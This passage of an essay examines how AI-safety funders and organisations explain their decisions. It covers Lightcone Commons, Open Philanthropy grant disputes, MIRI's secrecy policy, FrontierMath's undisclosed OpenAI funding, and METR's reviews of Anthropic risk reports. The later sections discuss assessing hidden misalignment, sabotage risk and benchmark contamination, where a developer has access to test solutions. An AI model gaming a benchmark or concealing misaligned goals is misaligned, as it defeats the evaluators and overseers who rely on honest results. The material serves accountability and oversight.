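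However, few people qualify as prospective funders. Lightcone Commons is for people who give away at least $100,000 a year, and Habryka wants there to be a substantial chance that they will distribute at least $50,000 in the coming round. Mowshowitz adds in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that participants must be trusted to keep information confidential.

| Material | Prospective funders and evaluators | Applicants | The public |
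|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | All | Their own | None by default |
| An evaluator's order of priorities | Yes, by default | If the evaluator publishes it | If the evaluator publishes it |
| Written evaluations | Nearly all | Not through the platform's sharing settings | If the evaluator publishes them elsewhere |
| Grants | Yes | Their own | A report on the first round, and whatever funders and evaluators publish |

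Longview Philanthropy similarly restricts its audience by sending reports on its private funds directly to donors (*join 2000 people donating through the ecf*).

### Candour for money

Lightcone Commons encourages evaluators to explain their priorities but doesn't require it. Evaluators do have a financial reason to explain them, because they earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and funders are more likely to follow someone whose reasoning they can read. The fee could pay for the time that writing takes, but it could also reward evaluators for sounding more certain than they are.

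Van Nostrand, who argued that people should be easy to argue with, agreed to evaluate in the first round, as did Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and Habryka. Evaluators can write frankly about applicants because applicants can't see the evaluations, even under the widest sharing setting. But this also means applicants can't correct mistakes that funders might act on, whereas the EA Hotel's founder was able to correct mistakes in 2019.

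Evaluators also don't have to read every application. Staff read them first and rate them from one to five stars. A commenter on the launch post asked whether this would let the staff's criteria influence where the money went. It could, since a busy evaluator may start with the highest-rated applications. Outsiders can't check whether this happens because they can't see the ratings.

In other public comments, someone who appeared to help run SFF pointed out mistakes in Habryka's account of its process, and he made small corrections to the post. An applicant from India disputed his warning that it was almost impossible to send grants there, and suggested paying for research under a contract instead. Habryka thought this was a fair point and promised to look into it, though Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* includes the same warning. These comments were about the rules. Objections to individual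 grants would mostly be in the private discussions.

### What the public can see

The first round is over, and the Lightcone Commons homepage has a public report on what it funded. Funders may also announce their own grants, and evaluators may publish their order of priorities, along with how much of each recommendation received funding. Readers would learn more from that than from SFF's sums. In the example with Ana and Ben, they would see that both put the lab first, but they would learn why only if the evaluators also published their reasons.

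Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund have a particular interest in those reasons, because the fund planned to put about $2 million into the first round. Many of them give far too little to qualify as prospective funders, so they can't read the evaluations that guide how their money is spent, even though wealthy people with no connection to the fund can. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised to publish writeups of representative grants.

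Lightcone Commons also imports some recent applications from Manifund. Anyone can read those on Manifund's website and form an opinion before the round ends, without seeing what the evaluators think. Anyone who spots a problem can raise it there, and a regrantor or evaluator may notice it.

Manifund's *Trace* database gathers AI safety grants from public sources and lets users browse by grant, funder or recipient. This makes it easier to compare funders and to see which groups depend on a single funder and which are supported by several. To find the reasons behind a grant, users have to go back to the funder, which may provide a page of argument, a single sentence from a regrantor, or no explanation.

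## What outsiders did with the public record: disputed grants and funding investigations

Outsiders have asked Open Philanthropy about puzzling entries in its grants database, and some have added up hundreds of entries to draw conclusions about its influence. These efforts could lead to a corrected fact, an explanation or a changed decision, and explanations were by far the easiest to get.

### Wytham Abbey

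In April 2022 the Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, to host workshops and conferences. Open Philanthropy had committed most of the money in November 2021, and later listed two grants totalling £17.3 million (about $23.2 million) for buying, renovating and running the house. The charity would sell the house if it proved less cost-effective than the alternatives, and spend the proceeds on its other work.

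In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, there was still no grant page. A forum user came across a press description of the "palatial estate" and asked for an explanation in *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey*. One critic thought the charity had bought a 2,500-acre estate, but Shakeel Hashim replied that it had bought the house and less than 1% of that land.

The Open Philanthropy employee who had investigated the grant then explained it at length on the forum. Her team had surveyed about 200 people interested in longtermism, which prioritises the long-term future, and many said that in-person events had strongly influenced them. Hiring a venue near one of the movement's main centres often cost $30,000 to $100,000 per event. Because the charity could resell the house, she estimated the cost in the low millions of dollars rather than at the full price. She had been unsure about the upkeep,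 the speed of the purchase and the number of events. But money seemed abundant in 2021, and staff were experimenting with approving ready-to-go proposals by default. She blamed the missing grant page on a backlog.

She also mentioned that she sat on the charity's board. A commenter with 12 years' experience in nonprofits was astounded that she could assess an application for more than £10 million from a charity she helped to govern, and thought a colleague should have done it. Another replied that Open Philanthropy could reasonably accept the conflict, since she had nothing personal to gain and her inside knowledge was presumably why she was on the board. Open Philanthropy doesn't mention her dual role on the Wytham page, although it disclosed personal ties on its OpenAI page in 2017.

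In spring 2024 Effective Ventures announced that it would close the venue and sell the house, after input from its major donors. Habryka suspected that the donors were protecting their reputation. In the discussion under *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, he argued that selling at a large discount, or leaving the house empty for years, made no economic sense. He thought the decision would show online critics that they could force effective altruists to abandon useful projects.

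The employee who had led Open Philanthropy's new evaluation disagreed. The evaluation counted the rent that events saved, the events that would not otherwise have happened, and improvements in event quality. Together, these benefits were worth less than the running costs under the funder's current bar, though they would comfortably have cleared the lower bar it used before November 2022. Public relations was among the ten most important considerations but not among the top three. The evaluator admitted that a more favourable result would have led to more work on the reputational question and might still have ended in a recommendation to stop.

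This was a good account of the reasoning, but it contained no figures. One reader tried to supply some by assuming that owning the property costs 5% of its value each year, or about $750,000. Spread over 20 retreats, that comes to $37,500 each, compared with perhaps $20,000 to put up 25 people elsewhere in Oxford for four nights. The reader had to guess every input, so the estimate couldn't show whether the evaluator was right.

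The sale tested the original investigator's estimate. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reported that the house sold for £5.95 million. *Guy Raveh's quick takes* compared this with a purchase price of just under £15 million and put the loss at about £9 million. That is roughly $12 million at the exchange rate on the grant page, well above the low millions of dollars in her model. She had also thought it unlikely that most of the investment would be lost, but about 60% of the purchase price was lost. Renovation and running costs add to the loss, while the rent that event organisers saved reduces it. Outsiders could make this comparison only because she had explained her model after the criticism.

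Readers therefore got one fact corrected and two detailed explanations. It is less clear whether they influenced the decision to sell. If the evaluator's account is right, the house would probably have lost its funding anyway once FTX's money disappeared. But the criticism did change the standard for later grants. Berger wrote that he regretted not objecting to the purchase when he was co-chief executive, because an "effective altruist castle" had hurt people who had nothing to do with it. He now wanted a higher bar for spending that could look profligate.

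A page published in April 2022 that included the resale condition and the board seat would probably have prevented the suspicion that the funder was hiding something, but probably not the jokes about a castle. Both claims are judgements. Writing the page before approval might also have made staff think harder about how the purchase would look, which the investigator regretted not doing.

### Helena

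The grant to Helena was much smaller. A forum user called DizzyMarmot, who occasionally looked through health funders' databases, found that Open Philanthropy had awarded Helena $500,000 in November 2022. The text in Open Philanthropy's *Helena health security policy* has only two sentences, one giving the amount and its purpose, to support Helena's policy work on health security, and the other naming the funder's focus area.

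According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, grant pages were supposed to describe the grant "and why we made it". The only reason given on Helena's grant page was that the grant fit a focus area.

In 2023 DizzyMarmot asked on the forum why Open Philanthropy had chosen Helena and what the money would pay for. The post also led to talk of nepotism. The investigator, who led the funder's biosecurity work, replied that neither he nor Open Philanthropy had a conflict of interest. He said he was introduced to Helena in September 2022, called references about its claims of past impact, and considered concerns similar to those in the post. He still thought the case was strong enough for a "hits-based" bet, meaning a grant that will probably fail but could succeed spectacularly. He added that the bar for funding was lower at the time.

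He didn't explain what success would look like, so readers tried to work it out themselves. One defender suggested that critics could call the grant obviously bad only if they were about 90% sure it wouldn't bring in $5 million for reducing existential risks. The arithmetic is right, since a 10% chance of $5 million is worth $500,000. But the defender had no inside information that this was the aim, and later struck out the argument because some critics might object on principle rather than on expected value. Unlike defenders of the OpenAI grant, defenders of the Helena grant had almost no written rationale that could show their guesses were wrong.

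DizzyMarmot would have accepted a statement that private information justified the risk, even if it left the questions unanswered, but the investigator's reply hadn't quite said that. DizzyMarmot also wanted a little more detail about the work, calling the page "about the least descriptive grant on the website". Another user proposed that a few independent people read the confidential reasons and report only whether the grant seemed reasonable, but thought this would be too cumbersome for most grants.

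The exchange produced a partial explanation and a denial of nepotism that outsiders couldn't check, but it didn't change the grant. Judging by how little the critic asked for, a slightly longer page would more plausibly have prevented this dispute than any other here. Three sentences on what Helena would do, what the funder hoped it would achieve and whether the case relied on private information might have been enough.

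### Benchmarks for AI agents

defun (2024), in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, raised a different kind of objection, which was that two safety grants might make AI more dangerous. Open Philanthropy had asked for proposals to build benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. These were to cover agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps. It gave $1,045,620 to a Princeton University project led by Karthik Narasimhan on software engineering tasks, and $547,452 to one at Carnegie Mellon University led by Graham Neubig on web-based office work.

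Both professors were also building agents. Narasimhan had written on his LinkedIn profile that his goal was "to build intelligent agents" that learn from experience. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main product, OpenDevin, was an open-source agent for developing software. defun therefore argued that the grants advanced AI capabilities.

A benchmark can do this in at least two ways. Researchers who want to know the most a model can do may have to build a good agent around it, which other people can then use. A published score also gives developers a target. But a safety group or government that can't measure what agents do will struggle to notice when agents become dangerous, and people who build agents are likely to know how to test them.

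Open Philanthropy had partly answered the complaint before anyone made it. In a webinar announcing the call, Max Nadeau said researchers would put some effort into making capable agents, but that staff expected most of the effort to go into measurement. Staff also discussed the risk of speeding up AI there and ran a survey about it. defun linked to both and acknowledged that the funder had known about the problem.

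So defun had no error to correct and already had a general explanation. The post added information about the two grantees that the quoted grant descriptions left out, but it led to no known change in either grant. Fuller descriptions could have stated how much of each budget would pay for building agents and whether All Hands AI could use the results. Critics could then have tested Nadeau's claim that measurement would come first. That would probably have made the dispute more precise without ending it, because someone who thinks good benchmarks speed up AI would object even if the professors built no agents.

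### From grants to influence in Washington

Other investigators focused less on whether a grant was good than on what the funder was getting for its money. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A later Politico article covered the funder's grants to RAND, a large policy research organisation that had advised on President Biden's executive order on AI.

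The payments and the fellows' jobs were facts that other people could check. The claim that the fellows would promote their funder's view of AI risk, or neglect more immediate harms such as discrimination, was an inference. To test it, someone would need information that a grants database can't provide: who chose the fellows, who set their work, and whether their offices acted differently from similar offices without fellows.

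Open Philanthropy had also publicly explained its preference for training and policy advice in 2020. That explanation didn't prevent the controversy three years later, which suggests that a longer page on Horizon wouldn't have prevented it either. Critics objected to a private funder having this kind of influence at all, so knowing the reasons for it very probably wouldn't have satisfied them.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture, has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development, according to the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). She traced much of their money to a few donors associated with effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and FTX's founder. In October 2026 she published a new map with a total of nearly $3 billion.

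Such totals depend heavily on what the compiler counts:

| Total | Compiler | What is known about the count |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million and $883 million | Two earlier summaries | Public data, without the Future of Life Institute (FLI) |
| About $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion | Weiss-Blatt | The same two summaries plus $665 million for FLI |
| Nearly $3 billion | Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | A later map of the network |
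| $5.9 billion spent and $37.8 billion pledged | Bull Moose Project, 2026 | A donor network centred on Coefficient Giving |

Weiss-Blatt explained the addition of FLI in a post saved in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks. FLI campaigns on AI risk and also makes grants, so leaving it out would be a serious omission. But almost all of the $665 million came from a single cryptocurrency gift from Buterin. Adding that sum to other funders' grants mixes money a charity has received with money that has already paid for work.

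It also creates a risk of double counting. A compiler who includes both Buterin's gift to FLI and FLI's grants to other groups counts the same dollars twice. With more steps, the error grows. Someone who included donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, the fund's planned $2 million payment into Lightcone Commons and the resulting grants to projects would count the same $2 million three times, for a total of $6 million.

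Double counting may have a more modest effect on a larger total. If a fifth of the original money passed through one intermediary and the compiler counted it at both steps, a published total of $3 billion would represent $2.5 billion of original money. That $500 million error wouldn't refute Weiss-Blatt's claim that a few donors provide much of the money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s totals for 2025 support that claim.

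The Bull Moose Project's figure of $5.9 billion is harder to interpret. Coefficient Giving's own figures for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding come to only about $1.5 billion for 2024 to 2026, including what it expected to commit this year. The rest must come from other years, other donors or other kinds of work, and the total means little without that breakdown. The pledges of $37.8 billion are even less useful for working out what anyone has paid for so far. Moynihan, writing in the New York Post, reported that the network had also given more than $611 million to political candidates and other political groups.

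### Officials and inferred motives

In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited Weiss-Blatt's research when he accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of using $1 billion to manufacture public distrust of AI. He argued that the "propaganda money" had worked, pointing to polls in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

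The polls can't show that the donations caused the difference between the two countries, because the countries also differ in their media, politics and economies. The writer Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction risks that the donors emphasise. If he is right, that counts against Sacks, because a successful campaign should have spread the donors' fears. Adelstein also thought the network was more fragmented than its critics claimed. Weiss-Blatt considers it a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one.

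Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that AI had enormous potential but posed unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. The published reply didn't dispute the $1 billion figure or explain any particular grant. This is understandable, since Sacks had attacked the funder's purpose rather than a decision it could defend with evidence.

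Bass (2026) went further in inferring motives from funding, in a piece he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He wrote that Good Ventures held Anthropic shares worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Good Ventures also funds much of the AI safety field. Bass concluded that METR, which reviews Anthropic's safety claims, depended on Anthropic's success and was effectively "on Anthropic's payroll". He said the same money paid for journalism that made AI seem frightening, and he called for a congressional investigation.

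A foundation whose assets rise with one company's share price has a real conflict of interest, even if it gives away all the profits. But a funder owning shares in a company doesn't mean the company pays the funder's grantees, and Bass offers no example of METR changing a finding to protect Anthropic. METR's criticism of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 is evidence against the simplest version of his theory. It doesn't rule out subtler pressure, such as a reluctance to recommend something that would badly damage the company.

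Arguments of this kind can also discredit almost anyone. Sacks is a venture capitalist who favours light regulation of AI, so a critic could dismiss his views by pointing to his career. A more useful question is how a funder's staff handle the Anthropic shares when they consider a grant to a group that assesses Anthropic. Readers could learn this from the staff's reasons for the grant, but not from the amount.

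These investigations helped the public learn who funds whom, and they led to a general statement from the funder. None of the accounts identifies a grant that changed as a result. Publishing fuller reasons would probably have helped neutral readers more than the critics, some of whom would have searched them for damaging quotations. Karnofsky had predicted this sort of misinterpretation and harassment in 2016. Still, not explaining its reasons didn't protect the funder, because the critics needed only the names and the sums to make their case.

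### The donor's reputation

In mid-2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not enter new ones in the near term. It wanted to narrow its work to strategies that its leaders believed in and had time to engage with. Berger apologised to the affected grantees. He said that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore, for example, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures would not fund it. He also warned that relying so heavily on one donor was a structural risk.

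The announcement did not list all the areas. Forum users wanted a full list because other donors needed to know where the funding gaps would be. One user compiled a partial list that included wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds. Another criticised Good Ventures, thinking it was cutting animal welfare to spend more on AI, but withdrew the criticism and apologised after someone explained that the budget for farm animals wasn't changing and that some AI work was also losing support.

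Moskovitz apparently gave his own explanation in comments that now appear as anonymous because he has deleted his account. He wrote that every cause took energy as well as money, and that the energy was harder to justify where he lacked conviction, as with insect welfare. He also worried about retribution for his political work. He said Good Ventures hadn't explained itself more thoroughly on the forum because "we've communicated on the forum before". The tax on legibility that Van Nostrand described had evidently influenced Moskovitz, who provided most of the money.

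Habryka thought reputation explained more than this. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) introduces a podcast in which he argued that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. According to Habryka, a project's risk of embarrassment had to be obviously low, not just low, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

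A funder may miss a project because its risk is low but not obviously low. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing a scandal, but explaining why the chance is so small takes an hour. If staff can't get an hour with the donor, they may never propose the project, and outsiders will see neither a grant nor a refusal.

Habryka was not a neutral observer, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding all of his organisation's work except LessWrong. TimothyTelleenLawton called the podcast "pretty one sided". Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

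The Wytham evaluation provides the best independent support for Habryka's account. The evaluator expected that Open Philanthropy's leaders, and possibly Tuna and Moskovitz, would look more closely than usual at any recommendation to keep funding the house. This probably made the evaluator less willing to spend time looking for ways to save the project. So the prospect of the donors' scrutiny affected the work before they had seen a recommendation, much as Habryka describes. But the evaluator said that reputation was not the main reason for the outcome, and one controversial grant is weak evidence about hundreds of others.

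Nearly every grant that reaches the funder's conditional approval stage goes ahead. This could be because staff have already dropped everything the donor might dislike, or because they are good at recognising strong grants. The approval rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Good Ventures later relaxed some of the restrictions. In an update of 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again open to supporting work on digital minds, and would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, case by case. Staff didn't attribute this to the criticism, and they thought the practical effect was modest because they now worked with more donors.

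Publishing a list of the excluded areas in 2024, with a sentence on each, would probably have prevented the misunderstanding about animals and saved applicants some effort. It would have done less to settle the argument with Habryka, whose claim was about projects that staff never proposed. Outsiders could test that claim only if Open Philanthropy also published examples of work it had turned down because of the donor's concerns.

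## How AI safety organisations and developers explain their own decisions

AI safety organisations and developers also ask outsiders to accept conclusions that outsiders can't easily check. A research group wants donors to believe its work is worth funding, and a developer wants the public to believe its models are safe enough to use. Both often have evidence they don't want to publish. They can say so and explain why, or show the evidence to a reviewer who reports on it.

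### MIRI stops publishing by default

In 2016, Open Philanthropy paid experts to review MIRI's papers. Two years later, in November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private, a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default" research (MIRI 2018). Staff would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety.

The research aimed at "deconfusion", or finding clear ways to think about confusing questions. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave several reasons for keeping it private. Clearer ideas about intelligence might help people build powerful AI sooner. Researchers who worried about this might avoid promising ideas, and keeping work private by default would free them from judging the danger of each idea as they had it. They could also concentrate on the research instead of explaining half-formed ideas,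 which Soares thought were of little use to outsiders.

MIRI's reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. The danger of speeding up AI is a reason to hide results even from people who want to check them. The wish to concentrate is only a reason not to write results up, and MIRI could have kept its focus while showing rough notes to a trusted reviewer.

The announcement was transparent by Muehlhauser's standard, because MIRI told readers that the evidence was missing and why, but it wasn't legible by Van Nostrand's, since donors couldn't check the case for the new work. Donors could still check some other things, because MIRI's 2018 report to them listed recent public work on an older line of research, named two forthcoming papers, and disclosed that MIRI had gained only two research staff towards a goal of ten for 2018 and 2019.

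MIRI opened a fundraiser within days of the announcement and raised $946,981 from 345 donors, passing its first target of $500,000 but missing its second of $1.2 million (MIRI 2018). We can't tell from this whether secrecy reduced donations, because nobody knows what MIRI would have raised otherwise. But donors gave about $2,700 on average, and someone who gives that much can hardly expect a private briefing, whereas Open Philanthropy, which recommended another $2.65 million in 2019, could at least ask for one.

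MIRI's policy drew little public argument on LessWrong, where the announcement, Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), received 12 comments. Five months later, the Long-Term Future Fund's explanation of 23 grants received more than 180 on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forums have different readers, which may explain the gap, but we would also see it if organisations that explain their decisions more fully face more argument as a result.

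In December 2020 MIRI told supporters that the research programme had largely failed. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main effort. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical work, because it now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

Donors could believe MIRI's admission of failure more easily than a claim of success, because an organisation gains little by falsely announcing that it has failed. However, they learned of the failure two years and at least one fundraiser later. Other researchers also had few published results to help them work out what had gone wrong, or whether MIRI had given up on a good idea. A confidential reviewer might have warned donors sooner, but might also have been as hopeful as the staff.

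### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that it kept secret so that AI models couldn't learn the answers in training. The best models solved less than 2% of the problems. Epoch didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for the work.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of Epoch's problems. OpenAI had apparently told Epoch not to disclose its funding until that day, according to Fortune (2025). In January a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep their problems confidential, but The Decoder reported that most believed only Epoch would use them.

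Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, but that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission, particularly for the mathematicians' sake. He also disclosed that OpenAI could see a large fraction of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them, and Besiroglu said a separate "holdout" set, unseen by OpenAI, would let Epoch check results independently.

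That explanation soon needed correcting. The forum user bruce pointed out that the holdout set didn't exist yet, linking to a post by Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer. The Decoder reported that Glazer believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout problems itself.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the fullest account. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch was still assembling that set of 50 problems and would give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions, so describing the set as "unseen" had been too strong. Epoch conceded that it hadn't communicated clearly enough about its relationship with OpenAI.

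Each disclosure gave readers a different reason to doubt the 25% score. The funding suggested that OpenAI had a motive to want a good score, and access to the solutions gave it a way to get one unfairly. Outsiders couldn't check a verbal promise. A holdout set is better because it doesn't depend on the promise, but 50 problems are too few for a precise test. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would get between 7 and 18 of the 50 right about 95% of the time. Epoch could therefore catch a model that had memorised most of the answers, but probably not one with a modest unfair advantage.

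In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. The gap between this score and OpenAI's December result shows why readers needed a test by someone other than the company that owned the problems. It isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, since, as Epoch suggested, OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems in December.

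Scrutiny led to an apology and a promise from Besiroglu that in future projects Epoch would try to tell contributors from the start who was paying, who would get the data and what it was for. But this depended on a contractor with inside knowledge, because nobody could have discovered the terms of the contract by reading the benchmark.

### Anthropic's case that the danger is low

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in arguing its case publicly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting against people's intentions in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy away from explaining most grants, was a co-author.

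Anthropic published its pilot sabotage risk report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for its review, so METR could compare what the public would see with the original text.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers three kinds of catastrophic risk. One is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" and set out its case in eight numbered claims.

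Anthropic claims, for example, that severe, hidden misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and its tests of them. It concludes from the first and last that such misalignment is "unlikely", and from the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Weaker arguments can together justify a stronger conclusion, but not if the same mistake undermines all of them. A sceptical reader can see where Anthropic combines the arguments and dispute that step, which is what Muehlhauser and Van Nostrand wanted authors to make possible.

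Anthropic also included a review of the assessment by Claude, its own AI. That may catch errors, but it is hardly outside scrutiny.

### Agreeing for different reasons

METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting much of the argument for them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk of this causing a catastrophe was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse for the survey to provide much evidence. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

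METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published reviews of both the original and the planned revision, recommending that people read the review of the original. This was a good decision because readers who saw only the corrected version might have thought Anthropic's first attempt was sounder than it was.

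In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the August report's case on misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's other reasons. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and thought less of one part of its case than they would have from the public evidence alone.

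METR and Anthropic both rated the risk as low, but their reasons are still important. Suppose one person thinks a model is safe because it is well behaved, and another thinks it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage. They will probably disagree about the next, more capable model. A reader who saw only the two ratings would miss this kind of difference.

### Less than two, or roughly two

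METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, this time for models that existed on 15 July. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had also read a private version of the August report, and the two versions gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared them. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor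 of 1.97.

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its estimate but equally consistent with 1.2, so outsiders could not tell from the public text how close to two the estimate was. Giving a range and a level of confidence, as Muehlhauser recommended for this kind of claim, would have prevented the problem.

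### What Anthropic redacted

On the same day METR published a much deeper investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study, which included around 15 interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

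METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most, but not all, of the team held this view.

Part of the evidence is public. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Under other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. A reader with only these figures could reasonably believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

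METR saw more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR reported that Anthropic wanted to withhold details that might help rival companies speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's findings, but he too defended the redactions on commercial grounds. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reason, and warned that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

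Anthropic has a serious reason for its redactions, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would increase the danger. The redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose each one serves, though METR can because it saw the hidden text. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could also estimate how much of the hidden material would help another developer.

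Safety reports can be published without heavy redaction. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the report covered the risk from AI agents inside the companies, so it may have depended less on commercial secrets.

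Six weeks before the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra set a higher standard than METR could then meet. She wrote Open Philanthropy's report on AI timelines and now works at METR. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepted that readers must generally trust evaluators not to lie. But she thought readers should be able to read the evidence on difficult scientific questions and form their own view, without having to trust evaluators' judgement. She added that this would let outsiders tell good evaluators from friendly ones.

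In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He also endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would give legislators access to the evidence without Anthropic's permission, although the public might still not see it.

### Anthropic says it has met its threshold

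Cotra interpreted METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

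Despite the timing, METR's work may not have prompted the statement. Anthropic had held the underlying data all along, and its upcoming sale of shares to the public gave it separate reasons to disclose such information. The statement also left the disagreement about the August report unresolved, because METR had asked whether the mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's November answer was about the future.

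### What confidential reviewers can and can't do

The terms of METR's work for Anthropic varied a good deal within a few months. The earliest of three examples is a summary in which METR (2026) assessed how well the model Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research.

| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and some tests by METR over ten working days | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final text |
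| Review of the case on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

METR could disclose the least in November because it had seen the most. A reviewer who studies a company's internal data learns many more secrets than one who reads only the company's prepared argument.

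A company's veto can distort the record even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid one. Readers also can't tell how many reviews a company has blocked. Jurkovic and colleagues partly addressed the concern about softened criticism by disclosing that they made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and didn't alter any conclusion.

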